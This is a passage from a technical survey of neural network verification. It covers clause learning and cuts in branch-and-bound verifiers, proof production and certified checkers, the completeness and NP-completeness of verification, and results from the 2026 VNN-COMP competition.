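BICCOS can also build several small search trees, each with different splits, before the main search. A cut from one tree is not automatically satisfied in another, so it can be useful there even if it still contains unnecessary decisions. NeuralSAT's restarts have a similar effect, but they build the trees one after another. BICCOS then continues with the tree it has expanded most often. It also processes subproblems near the root first, because they involve fewer decisions and so give shorter cuts.

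The table shows the percentage of queries verified. "Learned cuts" is BICCOS with strengthening but without the extra trees. "Automatic" adds extra trees, MIP cuts or both, depending on the size of the problem. The last column is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

| Queries | β-CROWN | MIP cuts | Learned cuts | Automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
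| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| OVAL22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Learned cuts improved on β-CROWN in every row. This is a cleaner test of learning than the NeuralSAT and DeepCDCL comparisons, because the underlying verifier and its branching rule stayed the same. MIP cuts were far better on OVAL22, where the networks are small enough for the MIP solver. The main advantage of learned cuts is that they are still available on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, which have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

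A small number of cuts can greatly reduce the number of subproblems. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS learned an average of 169 cuts per hard query, and the average number of subproblems fell from 63,810 to 18,614. On Tiny ImageNet it learned 135 cuts, but the number of subproblems barely changed, from 907 to 903. These averages cover only the queries each version solved, so they may understate the reduction because BICCOS's averages include harder queries that only it solved.

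### Implications found before a case is refuted

A verifier can also look for clauses before it has refuted any cases. For example, the two neurons with pre-activations z and z + 1 from the first section give the clause (¬r1 ∨ r2), because the first cannot be active unless the second is. Venus, which Elena Botoeva and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds such dependencies in the network and adds them to a MIP solver as constraints.

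Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS cuts with those of Venus2, the successor to Venus. To remove the advantage of a GPU, they gave the BICCOS cuts to a MIP solver as well. On all four sets of queries, the solver was faster with the BICCOS cuts than Venus2 was with its own. However, BICCOS first had to run its own branch-and-bound to find these cuts.

Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, search for implications more systematically. Before the main search, their method fixes each unstable neuron in each of its two phases in turn and runs a short bound calculation. If the calculation refutes a phase, the neuron must be in the other phase throughout the query. If it determines the phase of another neuron, the method records that the first neuron's phase implies the second's.

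In the three-neuron example, testing neuron 1 as inactive gives y ≤ 2.1, so neuron 1 must be active. Testing neuron 2 gives the same result. With both active, y is at most 2.1, which proves the query UNSAT without a search.

The method then uses these implications to shorten clauses learned during the search. Suppose a clause forbids a, b and c from all being active, and one of the implications is that b must be active whenever a is. The decision on b is then redundant, so the shorter clause forbids a and c from both being active. When implications are not enough, the method adds the decisions back one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most in the earlier tests, and stops as soon as the bounds refute the combination. The search repeats the initial tests after it permanently fixes more phases, because the tighter bounds may reveal new implications.

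Davis and Wu added this to two verifiers that already learned from refuted cases. Marabou did so with clauses derived from proofs, and α,β-CROWN did so with BICCOS. SafeNLP is a set of queries about networks that process text.

| Verifier | Queries | UNSAT solved before | UNSAT solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 | 137 |
| Marabou | SafeNLP | 242 | 266 |
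| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 |
| α,β-CROWN | Tiny ImageNet | 131 | 135 |

The initial and repeated tests took 19.2 per cent of the total time on MNIST and at most 6 per cent on every other set. There was little gain on satisfiable queries, where Marabou solved the same number on ACAS Xu, two more on MNIST and 21 fewer on SafeNLP. Davis and Wu suggest that the new search order happened to reach some counterexamples later. Like DeepCDCL's results on MNIST, this fits the way learned clauses work, which is by excluding regions without counterexamples, without identifying the regions that contain them.

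### Reusing conflicts in the next query

Many tasks require a series of similar queries about one network. For example, a program searching for the largest ε for which a classification is robust might try 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. Verifiers usually start each query from scratch.

Elsaleh and colleagues keep the conflicts from earlier queries. This is safe if the new query's input region and set of unwanted outputs each lie inside those of the old query. A conflict is a combination of phases that no input in the old region can have while also producing an unwanted output. The new query adds no inputs or unwanted outputs, so the conflict still holds.

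In the example, the clause (r1) stays valid if x1 is limited to at most 0.5, or if the unwanted condition becomes y > 2.7. It may fail if the condition becomes weaker. With y > 1.5, for example, the input (0.9, −1) is a counterexample because it gives y = 1.9 with neuron 1 inactive.

In the search for ε, a query can therefore inherit conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. For example, the query at 0.075 can reuse conflicts from the query at 0.1 but not from the one at 0.05.

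Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. At each subproblem, after the usual bound propagation, Marabou passes the settled phases and the inherited clauses to the SAT solver CaDiCaL, which either finds a contradiction or returns any further phases that the clauses force. Each recorded conflict can be just a copy of the verifier's decisions, because a new query builds a new search tree, and even a copied clause may rule out part of it.

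They tested three tasks:

- **Finding the largest robust ε.** On 1,000 MNIST images, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The number of images completed within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- **Splitting the input region.** The queries came from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. If a query timed out, the program divided its region in two, and both halves inherited its conflicts. On 491 queries that needed such splits, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times.
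- **Explaining a classification.** The program looked for a small set of pixels that fixes the predicted class of a traffic sign, whatever the values of the other pixels. The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, though the program often reached a given size sooner. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and the averages cover just those.

Inherited conflicts were rarely used. In the spacecraft task, each query recorded 7.9 conflicts on average, which led to only 1.7 refuted subproblems or forced phases. A refutation near the top of the tree can save a lot of work, which may explain how so few nearly halved the running time. The method should work with any branch-and-bound verifier, but the speed-ups were measured on Marabou.

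### Does learning or better bounding contribute more?

The closest comparison comes from two separate experiments with α,β-CROWN. In one, Zhou and colleagues added learned cuts to β-CROWN. In the other, Clip-and-Verify added complete clipping, which tightens bounds without learning from refuted cases. Both used the same sets of large image classifiers, for which the MIP solver contributed no cuts. The table shows the number of queries verified.

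| Queries | β-CROWN | With learned cuts | With clipping | With both | Most that could be verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 125 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 140 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The two methods gave almost the same improvement, and most of it added up when the verifier used both, so they seem to remove different subproblems. But both were added to a verifier that already had fast, tight bounds. The baseline of 119 and 135 queries came from bound propagation and case splitting without learning.

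Learning appears to matter more in Marabou than in α,β-CROWN. In Marabou, Davis and Wu's method solved up to 34 per cent more UNSAT queries. A likely reason is that Marabou takes longer on each subproblem, so avoiding one saves far more time. Dividing the average times by the average numbers of subproblems gives about 0.8 seconds per subproblem for Marabou on MNIST and about 0.002 seconds for α,β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv. On CNN-B-Adv, the method reduced the average number of subproblems by 71 per cent but the average time for UNSAT queries by only 10 per cent.

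Learning also depends on the bounds, because a verifier can learn a clause only after a bound has refuted a case. It can shorten the clause only if the bound still refutes the case with fewer decisions. Tighter bounds refute cases after fewer splits, so they produce shorter clauses. Davis and Wu's tests also tighten bounds. After the verifier tries both phases of a neuron, every other neuron must stay between the lower of its two lower limits and the higher of its two upper limits. Some of the gain in Marabou may therefore come from better bounds, although the method's main purpose is to learn clauses.

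On the evidence so far, better bounds have contributed more than learning, especially on GPUs. The gains from learning on GPUs have been mostly on UNSAT queries that were previously just too hard to solve.

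## Proofs of refutation

A user can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer requires trusting that the verifier was right every time it discarded a subproblem, because one mistake could hide a counterexample. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) points out that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code, and that competitions have caught verifiers declaring a property proved when a counterexample existed. Rounding errors, like bugs, can cause these wrong answers.

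Proving a program of that size correct is close to infeasible. Instead, a verifier can record the steps behind each UNSAT answer so that a much simpler program, a proof checker, can check them. SAT solvers already did this. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to real-valued networks in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* and built their method into Marabou.

### Proof trees

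A proof tree has the same shape as the verifier's search. Each inner node is a split on a neuron, with one child for each phase. Each leaf is a refuted subproblem with a certificate that its constraints contradict each other. If every split covers both phases and every certificate is valid, the original query has no counterexample.

For the small network with the unwanted condition y ≥ 2.5, the search from the section on case splitting gives a tree with three leaves: neuron 1 inactive, neuron 1 active with neuron 2 inactive, and both neurons active.

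### Farkas certificates

By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.5, and the weights in that sum serve as the certificate.

Marabou gives each neuron an extra variable, a = h − z, which is never negative and is 0 when the neuron is active. Making a neuron active therefore only changes limits on variables: a becomes at most 0, and z at least 0. The small network then has five equations:

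x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
h1 + h2 − y = 0
h1 − z1 − a1 = 0
h2 − z2 − a2 = 0

For the leaf with both neurons active, one certificate is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1). Adding the first three equations and subtracting the last two leaves

2·x1 + a1 + a2 − y = 0.

But x1 is at most 1, a1 and a2 are at most 0, and y is at least 2.5. The left-hand side is therefore at most 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it cannot equal 0.

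The third equation is enough to refute the other two leaves. If neuron 1 is inactive, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so h1 + h2 − y is again at most −0.5. If neuron 2 is inactive, the calculation is the same with h1 and h2 exchanged.

Checking these sums takes a few multiplications and additions. Finding the weights is harder, but Marabou does it with little extra computation. The simplex method reaches a contradiction by adding multiples of the original equations, so the solver only has to record the multiples.

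The second equation shows that z2 ≤ 2, but deriving h2 ≤ 2 also requires the ReLU. The proof records such a step as a lemma, with a certificate for z2 ≤ 2 and the name of the rule used to derive h2 ≤ 2 from it. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

A search can tighten limits many thousands of times, and most of the tightened limits never contribute to a refutation. For limits derived from equations, Isac and colleagues therefore keep only one certificate for each variable's current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. When a limit improves, the solver rewrites its certificate in terms of the original limits and the splits, so it can discard the intermediate steps.

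### Checking the tree

The checker first confirms that the root matches the query. It then goes through the tree, checks that each split covers both phases of a neuron that exists in the network, updates the limits, checks the lemmas and computes the weighted sum at each leaf. It does no search or division.

In the 2022 experiments, Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query. Certificates failed at 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. The SMT solver cvc5 then refuted each of the 77 failed leaves in under 20 seconds, which confirmed the other 16 UNSAT answers. cvc5 is far too slow to verify whole networks, but it can repair a faster solver's proof when only a few leaves fail.

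Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7 per cent on average. The experiments ran without the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so this figure excludes any slowdown from omitting them.

Proof size is a more serious problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. No known format avoids this in the worst case. If every UNSAT query had a polynomial-size proof, NP would equal coNP, settling a major open problem in complexity theory.

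### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could also contain bugs or make rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. It also proves that whenever this checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof works up the tree from the leaves. A valid certificate rules out every solution at its leaf, and any solution at a split would have to appear in one of the two children.

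The tests covered 276 proofs about a vehicle-collision network with 137 ReLUs and 180 proofs about a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. Both checkers accepted every proof.

| Average time per query | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Running the verified checker took more than four times as long as finding the answer. Desmartin and colleagues attribute some of the slowness to simple data structures, such as lists, which make programs easier to prove correct but slower to run. The checker also doesn't support lemmas based on the ReLU, so Marabou ran without that kind of tightening. This restricts the method to small networks.

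### Smaller proofs

Marabou stores lemmas as it finds them, including some that no refutation will use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unused ones. Each time Marabou refutes a leaf, the method identifies the lemmas that established the limits in the certificate, and the earlier lemmas those depend on. Once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where a lemma applies, it can delete the lemma if no refutation has used it.

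A second step removes lemmas that a certificate uses but doesn't need. Each leaf of the small network has a total of −0.5, and any negative total gives a contradiction. Suppose a lemma had lowered the limit on h2 from 2.3 to 2. Without it, the total for the leaf where neuron 1 is inactive would rise to −0.2, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed. The method removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first, which leaves each certificate with as few lemmas as possible. A variant starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, because removing one may make many others unnecessary.

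The table shows results on 180 ACAS Xu queries, run with 16 GB of memory. The averages cover only the queries that every version solved, and proof size is the number of certificates.

| Version | Proof size | Verification | Checking | UNSAT solved | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimization | 302,021 | 266 s | 66.4 s | 82 | 57 |
| Unused lemmas removed | 59,231 | 300 s | 8.7 s | 107 | 0 |
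| Smallest effect first | 52,890 | 295 s | 7.8 s | 104 | 11 |
| Most dependencies first | 53,145 | 288 s | 8.2 s | 96 | 20 |

The first step accounts for most of the reduction. It also solved the most queries, because it never ran out of memory, which had been the main obstacle. Across six sets of queries, the last version made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller.

### Leaves without certificates

Duong and colleagues' proof format, APTP, omits certificates and records only the combination of phases at each leaf. For the small network, the proof would list only the three combinations given above.

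The checker has to refute each leaf again. It translates the network, the query and the leaf's phases into the exact mixed-integer encoding from the section on case splitting, and uses Gurobi to check whether a solution exists. This works whatever method the verifier used to compute its bounds, so both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN can produce these proofs. The checker has only 800 lines of code, but the user also has to trust Gurobi, a large commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic. A leaf may still have hundreds of neurons with no fixed phase, so Gurobi may have to run its own search.

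The test set had 400 UNSAT queries on 16 image classifiers. NeuralSAT and the APTP checker finished 363 within 1,000 seconds each, compared with 70 for Marabou and its checker. Each total counts only queries that were both verified and checked, so the gap also reflects how many queries each verifier could solve. Marabou finished one of the 200 queries on the convolutional networks.

NeuralSAT's proofs had an average of 95 leaves with about 600 unstable neurons each, while α,β-CROWN's had 230 leaves with about 410 each, so a proof with fewer leaves can require more work at each leaf.

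### Reading a clause off a certificate

A Farkas certificate also shows which decisions a refutation used. In the leaf with both neurons active, the limits a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≤ 0 came from the two decisions, so the conflict clause is (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2).

In the leaf with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, the certificate used h1 ≤ 2, h2 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2.5. Only h2 ≤ 0 came from a decision, so the clause is (r2), although the verifier had made two decisions to reach the leaf. The remaining leaf gives (r1). Unit propagation then makes both neurons active, which violates the first clause, so the three clauses prove the query UNSAT.

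If a certificate uses a lemma, the verifier follows the lemma's own certificate back to the decisions the lemma depends on. In the three-neuron example from the previous section, no limit in the certificate comes from the decision on neuron 3, so the verifier can obtain (r1) from the certificate without computing another bound or solving another linear program.

The clause depends on which certificate the solver happens to find. The leaf that gave (r2) has another valid certificate, (1, 0, 1, −1, 0), which leaves

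x1 + x2 + a1 + h2 − y = 0.

The total is again at most −0.5, but this sum also uses a1 ≤ 0, so it gives the longer clause (¬r1 ∨ r2). Proof minimization can shorten some clauses, because removing a lemma also removes any decisions used only for that lemma.

### PICID: clauses and proofs from the same search

PICID joins the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou, which acts as the theory solver. The two programs communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for connecting SAT solvers to other solvers. The search goes as follows:

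1. CaDiCaL asks for a decision. PICID scores the possible phases by combining Marabou's own rule with VSIDS, a SAT rule that favours variables involved in recent conflicts.
2. Marabou fixes the chosen phase, tightens the limits and reports any other phases that follow.
3. If CaDiCaL needs the reason for one of these phases, PICID reads a clause off the certificate of the lemma that fixed it.
4. If Marabou refutes the subproblem, PICID reads a conflict clause off the certificate, and CaDiCaL adds it and backtracks.

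For an UNSAT answer, PICID combines CaDiCaL's record of its reasoning about clauses with Marabou's certificates, writing both in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs. Alethe requires a weight for every limit as well as every equation, and PICID takes these from the combined equation. With both neurons of the small network active, x1 ≤ 1 gets weight 2, and a1 ≤ 0, a2 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2.5 get weight 1 each.

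Carcara, an independent program, checks the result with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID. If PICID finds that one of its certificates is wrong, it leaves a "hole", a step marked as unproven, so that an exact solver can examine that subproblem later.

PICID can also divide a query among parallel workers. Each worker runs its own copy of both solvers and writes to a shared proof file. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins.

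Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe proofs. Each cell below gives the number of UNSAT answers, followed by the number whose proofs passed in full. The parallel version used 16 processor cores.

| Queries | Marabou | PICID | PICID, parallel | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 82 / 82 | 95 / 94 | 110 / 98 | 135 / 58 |
| cersyve (20) | 7 / 5 | 8 / 5 | 10 / 6 | not tested |
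| SafeNLP (1,080) | 202 / 156 | 246 / 200 | 263 / 216 | not tested |
| MNIST (540) | 165 / 157 | 209 / 201 | 215 / 207 | not tested |

Most of the missing proofs on SafeNLP and MNIST are for queries that preprocessing had already solved. On UNSAT queries that every version solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou on average, or 4 to 10.2 times with parallel workers. Clause learning may not account for the whole speedup, because PICID also chooses its splits differently. The results on SAT queries were mixed. On MNIST, PICID found 25 counterexamples without parallel workers, while Marabou found 36.

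Without parallel workers, PICID produced 504 proofs, and Carcara accepted 500 of them in full. Of the other four, one ACAS Xu proof and one cersyve proof each had a hole, and two cersyve proofs had invalid steps. On one cersyve query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. The holes in that proof marked the subproblems where the error could have occurred.

Parallel workers solved more queries but made proofs slower to check. On the ACAS Xu queries that all the verifiers solved, average checking time rose from 114 to 288 seconds, and 11 of the 110 parallel proofs exceeded the checker's time or memory limits. The workers do not share clauses, so they may prove many of the same facts separately.

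### Faster bounds are harder to certify

On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT gave 25 more UNSAT answers than parallel PICID but ended with 40 fewer checked proofs. It produced no proof for 55 of its answers, and the checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. ACAS Xu is a hard test for NeuralSAT's proof format, APTP, because an APTP proof consists entirely of phase splits and verifiers can solve these queries without them. Duong and colleagues had excluded ACAS Xu from their own experiments for this reason. A checked proof from NeuralSAT also gives weaker assurance than one from PICID, because NeuralSAT's checker relies on Gurobi's floating-point arithmetic.

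PICID's more detailed proofs make it slower. It averaged 226 seconds per query on the ACAS Xu UNSAT queries that all the verifiers solved. In the clipping experiments, α,β-CROWN took only slightly longer than that for its whole set of ACAS Xu queries, although it had a GPU and PICID ran on CPUs. Isac and colleagues say PICID is slower because it leaves out the fast linear bounding methods, which they call intrinsically complex to prove.

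The difficulty seems to be how much a proof would have to contain. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 from backward substitution is a weighted sum of the upper lines of two triangles and the network's equations, so it could serve as a certificate. But each upper line is valid only if the limits l and u on its neuron are correct. Those limits need certificates too, and in a deep network they depend on the limits in every earlier layer. A full proof from α,β-CROWN would also have to record the final slopes and multipliers for each refuted subproblem, and a checker would have to repeat the sums in exact arithmetic. PICID's developers plan to add proofs for such methods.

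## Completeness and what it costs

A proof lets a user check an UNSAT answer, but no proof exists until the verifier has finished its search. A complete verifier always finishes, given enough time. Branch-and-bound with phase splits can be complete for ReLU networks.

### Why phase splitting always finishes

If a query has n unstable neurons, the search tree has depth at most n and at most 2^n leaves, because each split fixes the phase of one more neuron. Once every phase is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region defined by linear inequalities, so a linear program (LP) can find the input in that region that comes closest to violating the property, or violates it most. If that input violates the property, it is a real counterexample, because no relaxation remains. Otherwise, the verifier discards the leaf, and it answers UNSAT once it has discarded every leaf. When the unwanted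 condition consists of alternatives joined by "or", each alternative gets its own LP.

In the small network, the four LPs give maxima of 2, 2, 2 and 0. The unwanted condition y ≥ 2 is therefore SAT, and y > 2 is UNSAT.

Discarding subproblems early doesn't weaken the argument, because a subproblem discarded using a sound bound can't contain a counterexample. The branching rule and the search order affect only the running time.

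The completeness argument holds only if the verifier can solve every leaf exactly. CROWN ignores the sign constraints that come with fixed ReLU phases, so it can fail to decide a leaf even when no ReLUs remain to split. The verifier then needs an LP solver, or multipliers like β-CROWN's set to their optimal values.

Completeness also requires exact arithmetic. If rounding turns the small network's maximum of 2 into 2.0000001, the answer for y > 2 changes from UNSAT to SAT. Most verifiers use floating-point numbers, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

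### Input cuts and smooth activation functions

Cutting the input region gives a weaker guarantee. The relaxation error shrinks as the boxes get smaller, so enough cuts will prove any property that holds with some margin. If a property holds with no margin, cutting may never prove it, as with the network in the section on case splitting that computes the larger of two numbers.

Input cuts can also miss a counterexample forever. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

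y = −ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(1/3 − x),

which equals −|x − 1/3|. If the unwanted condition is y ≥ 0, the only counterexample is x = 1/3. Cutting at midpoints gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on, but never 1/3. A verifier that tests only these points never finds the counterexample, and it can never discard the box that contains it. With phase splits, one case has the first neuron active and the second inactive. There, x is at least 1/3 and y = 1/3 − x, so an LP returns x = 1/3 immediately.

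The number of boxes also depends heavily on the number of inputs. If a proof needs boxes a tenth as wide as the region in every direction, a network with two inputs needs 100 of them and an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, needs 100,000. An image with 3,072 inputs would need 10^3072.

With smooth activation functions such as tanh, the property must also hold with a margin, however the verifier splits. Many properties meet this condition. Ladner and colleagues list 69 queries about power grids, on networks that include sigmoid and trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN, which splits such functions using an extension called GenBaB, solved 68 of the queries.

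### Turning a Boolean formula into a network

Verifying ReLU networks is hard in the worst case because a network can encode a Boolean formula. The proof reduces 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable when each clause has three literals, to verification. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

Katz and colleagues published a translation from formulas to ReLU networks in 2017. Edoardo Manino later adapted their idea for SAT ReLU, a set of test queries in the competition. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, his network has v inputs, one hidden layer of m + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The following construction has the same size.

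Each Boolean variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For the clause (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), the number of true literals is a + b + (1 − c). One ReLU detects when there are none:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b).

For the clause a ∨ b ∨ ¬c, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only assignment that violates the clause. For the other seven assignments, c − a − b is at most 0, so the ReLU outputs 0. The network's first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs over all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, y1 ≥ 1 means that every clause holds.

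Fractional inputs would spoil this. If every input is 0.5, each clause has 1.5 "true literals" and no ReLU detects a violation, so y1 = 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. A second gadget therefore forces each input x to be 0 or 1:

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The second output, y2, is the sum of these values over all inputs, so y2 ≤ 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

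The query is SAT, meaning some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Building the network takes little time, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU query would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula. The problem is also in NP, because a single LP can confirm that a counterexample exists once the right phases are known. It is therefore NP-complete.

The triangle relaxation is also too loose to refute any formula on these networks before the first split. For ReLU(x − 0.5), the upper side of the triangle is x/2, so the relaxed gadget can equal x − 2·(x/2) = 0 for every x, and the input with every value at 0.5 satisfies the relaxed constraints. Splitting on the neuron's phase makes the gadget exact again. The gadget equals 1 − x if the neuron is active, which forces x = 1, and x if it is inactive, which forces x = 0. Each split therefore assigns a value to one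 Boolean variable.

If the verifier splits only on these neurons, the LP refutes a subproblem exactly when unit propagation reaches a conflict. A clause with two false literals forces the third to be true in the LP as well. If no such clause or conflict remains, the LP stays feasible with every undecided input set to 0.5. On these networks, a verifier with the triangle relaxation effectively runs DPLL with a much slower form of unit propagation.

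SAT ReLU contains 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Manino knew the right answers in advance, so the set also tests verifiers for bugs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other tools solved all 100. The verifier NNV found a counterexample for all 50 satisfiable formulas but did not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable.

### Hard in the worst case

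NP-completeness means that no method solves every query in polynomial time, unless P equals NP, but it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The weights in the encoding are chosen to reproduce a formula, while a trained network's weights are not, and bounds often settle most of a trained network's neurons. Even the encoded formulas need not be hard. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, yet four verifiers solved every query within a time limit that averaged 100 seconds.

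The encoding also needs one input for each Boolean variable. When a network has few inputs, most phase combinations never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, the boundary between a neuron's phases is a hyperplane. N hyperplanes divide a space with d dimensions into at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + …

regions, where the terms count the ways to choose 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d of the hyperplanes. For the small network this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the four triangles. For 300 neurons and five inputs it gives about 2 × 10^10 regions, compared with 2^300 phase combinations. With 300 inputs or more, the formula gives the full 2^300. Deeper networks can have more regions, so the smaller figure is not a limit for ACAS Xu, but having only five inputs still rules out most combinations.

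### The 2026 competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries in 24 sets. Thirteen tools entered, and all ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Teams could choose a machine with a GPU or one with 64 processor cores and no GPU. A tool gained 10 points for each correct answer, lost 150 for each incorrect one, and received zero for each query it left unanswered. In each set, the best tool scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the maximum total was 2,400.

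The table shows the first six tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth. The last column also counts SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score | SAT | UNSAT | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
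| CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch-and-bound, as they did the previous year. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. PyRAT ran without a GPU that year and used one in 2026.

Vibecheck is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines several established techniques, including mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with its own GPU branch-and-bound solver.

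SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN without any splits, so its results show roughly how much splitting contributes. It solved 46 per cent of the queries, but proved only 27 per cent as many UNSAT as α,β-CROWN did. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. Its results also depended on the choice of queries, and on a set of malware classifiers it solved 149 of 150. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet it proved none UNSAT, because the developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed those sets, had removed the queries that CROWN can verify by itself.

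α,β-CROWN failed to answer 209 of the 3,373 queries correctly, almost always because it gave no answer in time. A complete method with a time limit can still return "unknown".

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The networks in the regular track range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is a weak predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved in six of the sets.

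| Queries | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
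| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The smallest network in the table was among the hardest to verify. Each of its queries covers a large part of the controller's state space, so only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them UNSAT. The camera queries have far more inputs, but some allow the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre, which leaves few neurons unstable. The size of the input region had the same effect when Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on an ACAS Xu network.

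The lattice networks have only two inputs. Their parameter counts are also inflated, because most of the weights are zero.

The shares of queries solved in different sets can't be directly compared, because the people who propose queries select them in different ways. The transformer set, for example, leaves out queries that a CROWN-like method can easily verify. Relusplitter, a program from George Mason University, allows a cleaner comparison because it rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons without changing the function it computes.

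One way to do this uses the identity

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t,

which holds for any t. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active and outputs z. With t = 2, the right-hand side replaces it with two neurons whose pre-activations both run from −1 to 1. Both are unstable. At z = 2 the true output is still 2, but the triangles now allow up to 2.5. The network computes the same values on this region, and only the verifier's job has become harder.

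On the 120 Relusplitter queries, which include original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all, NeuralSAT 108 and PyRAT 94.

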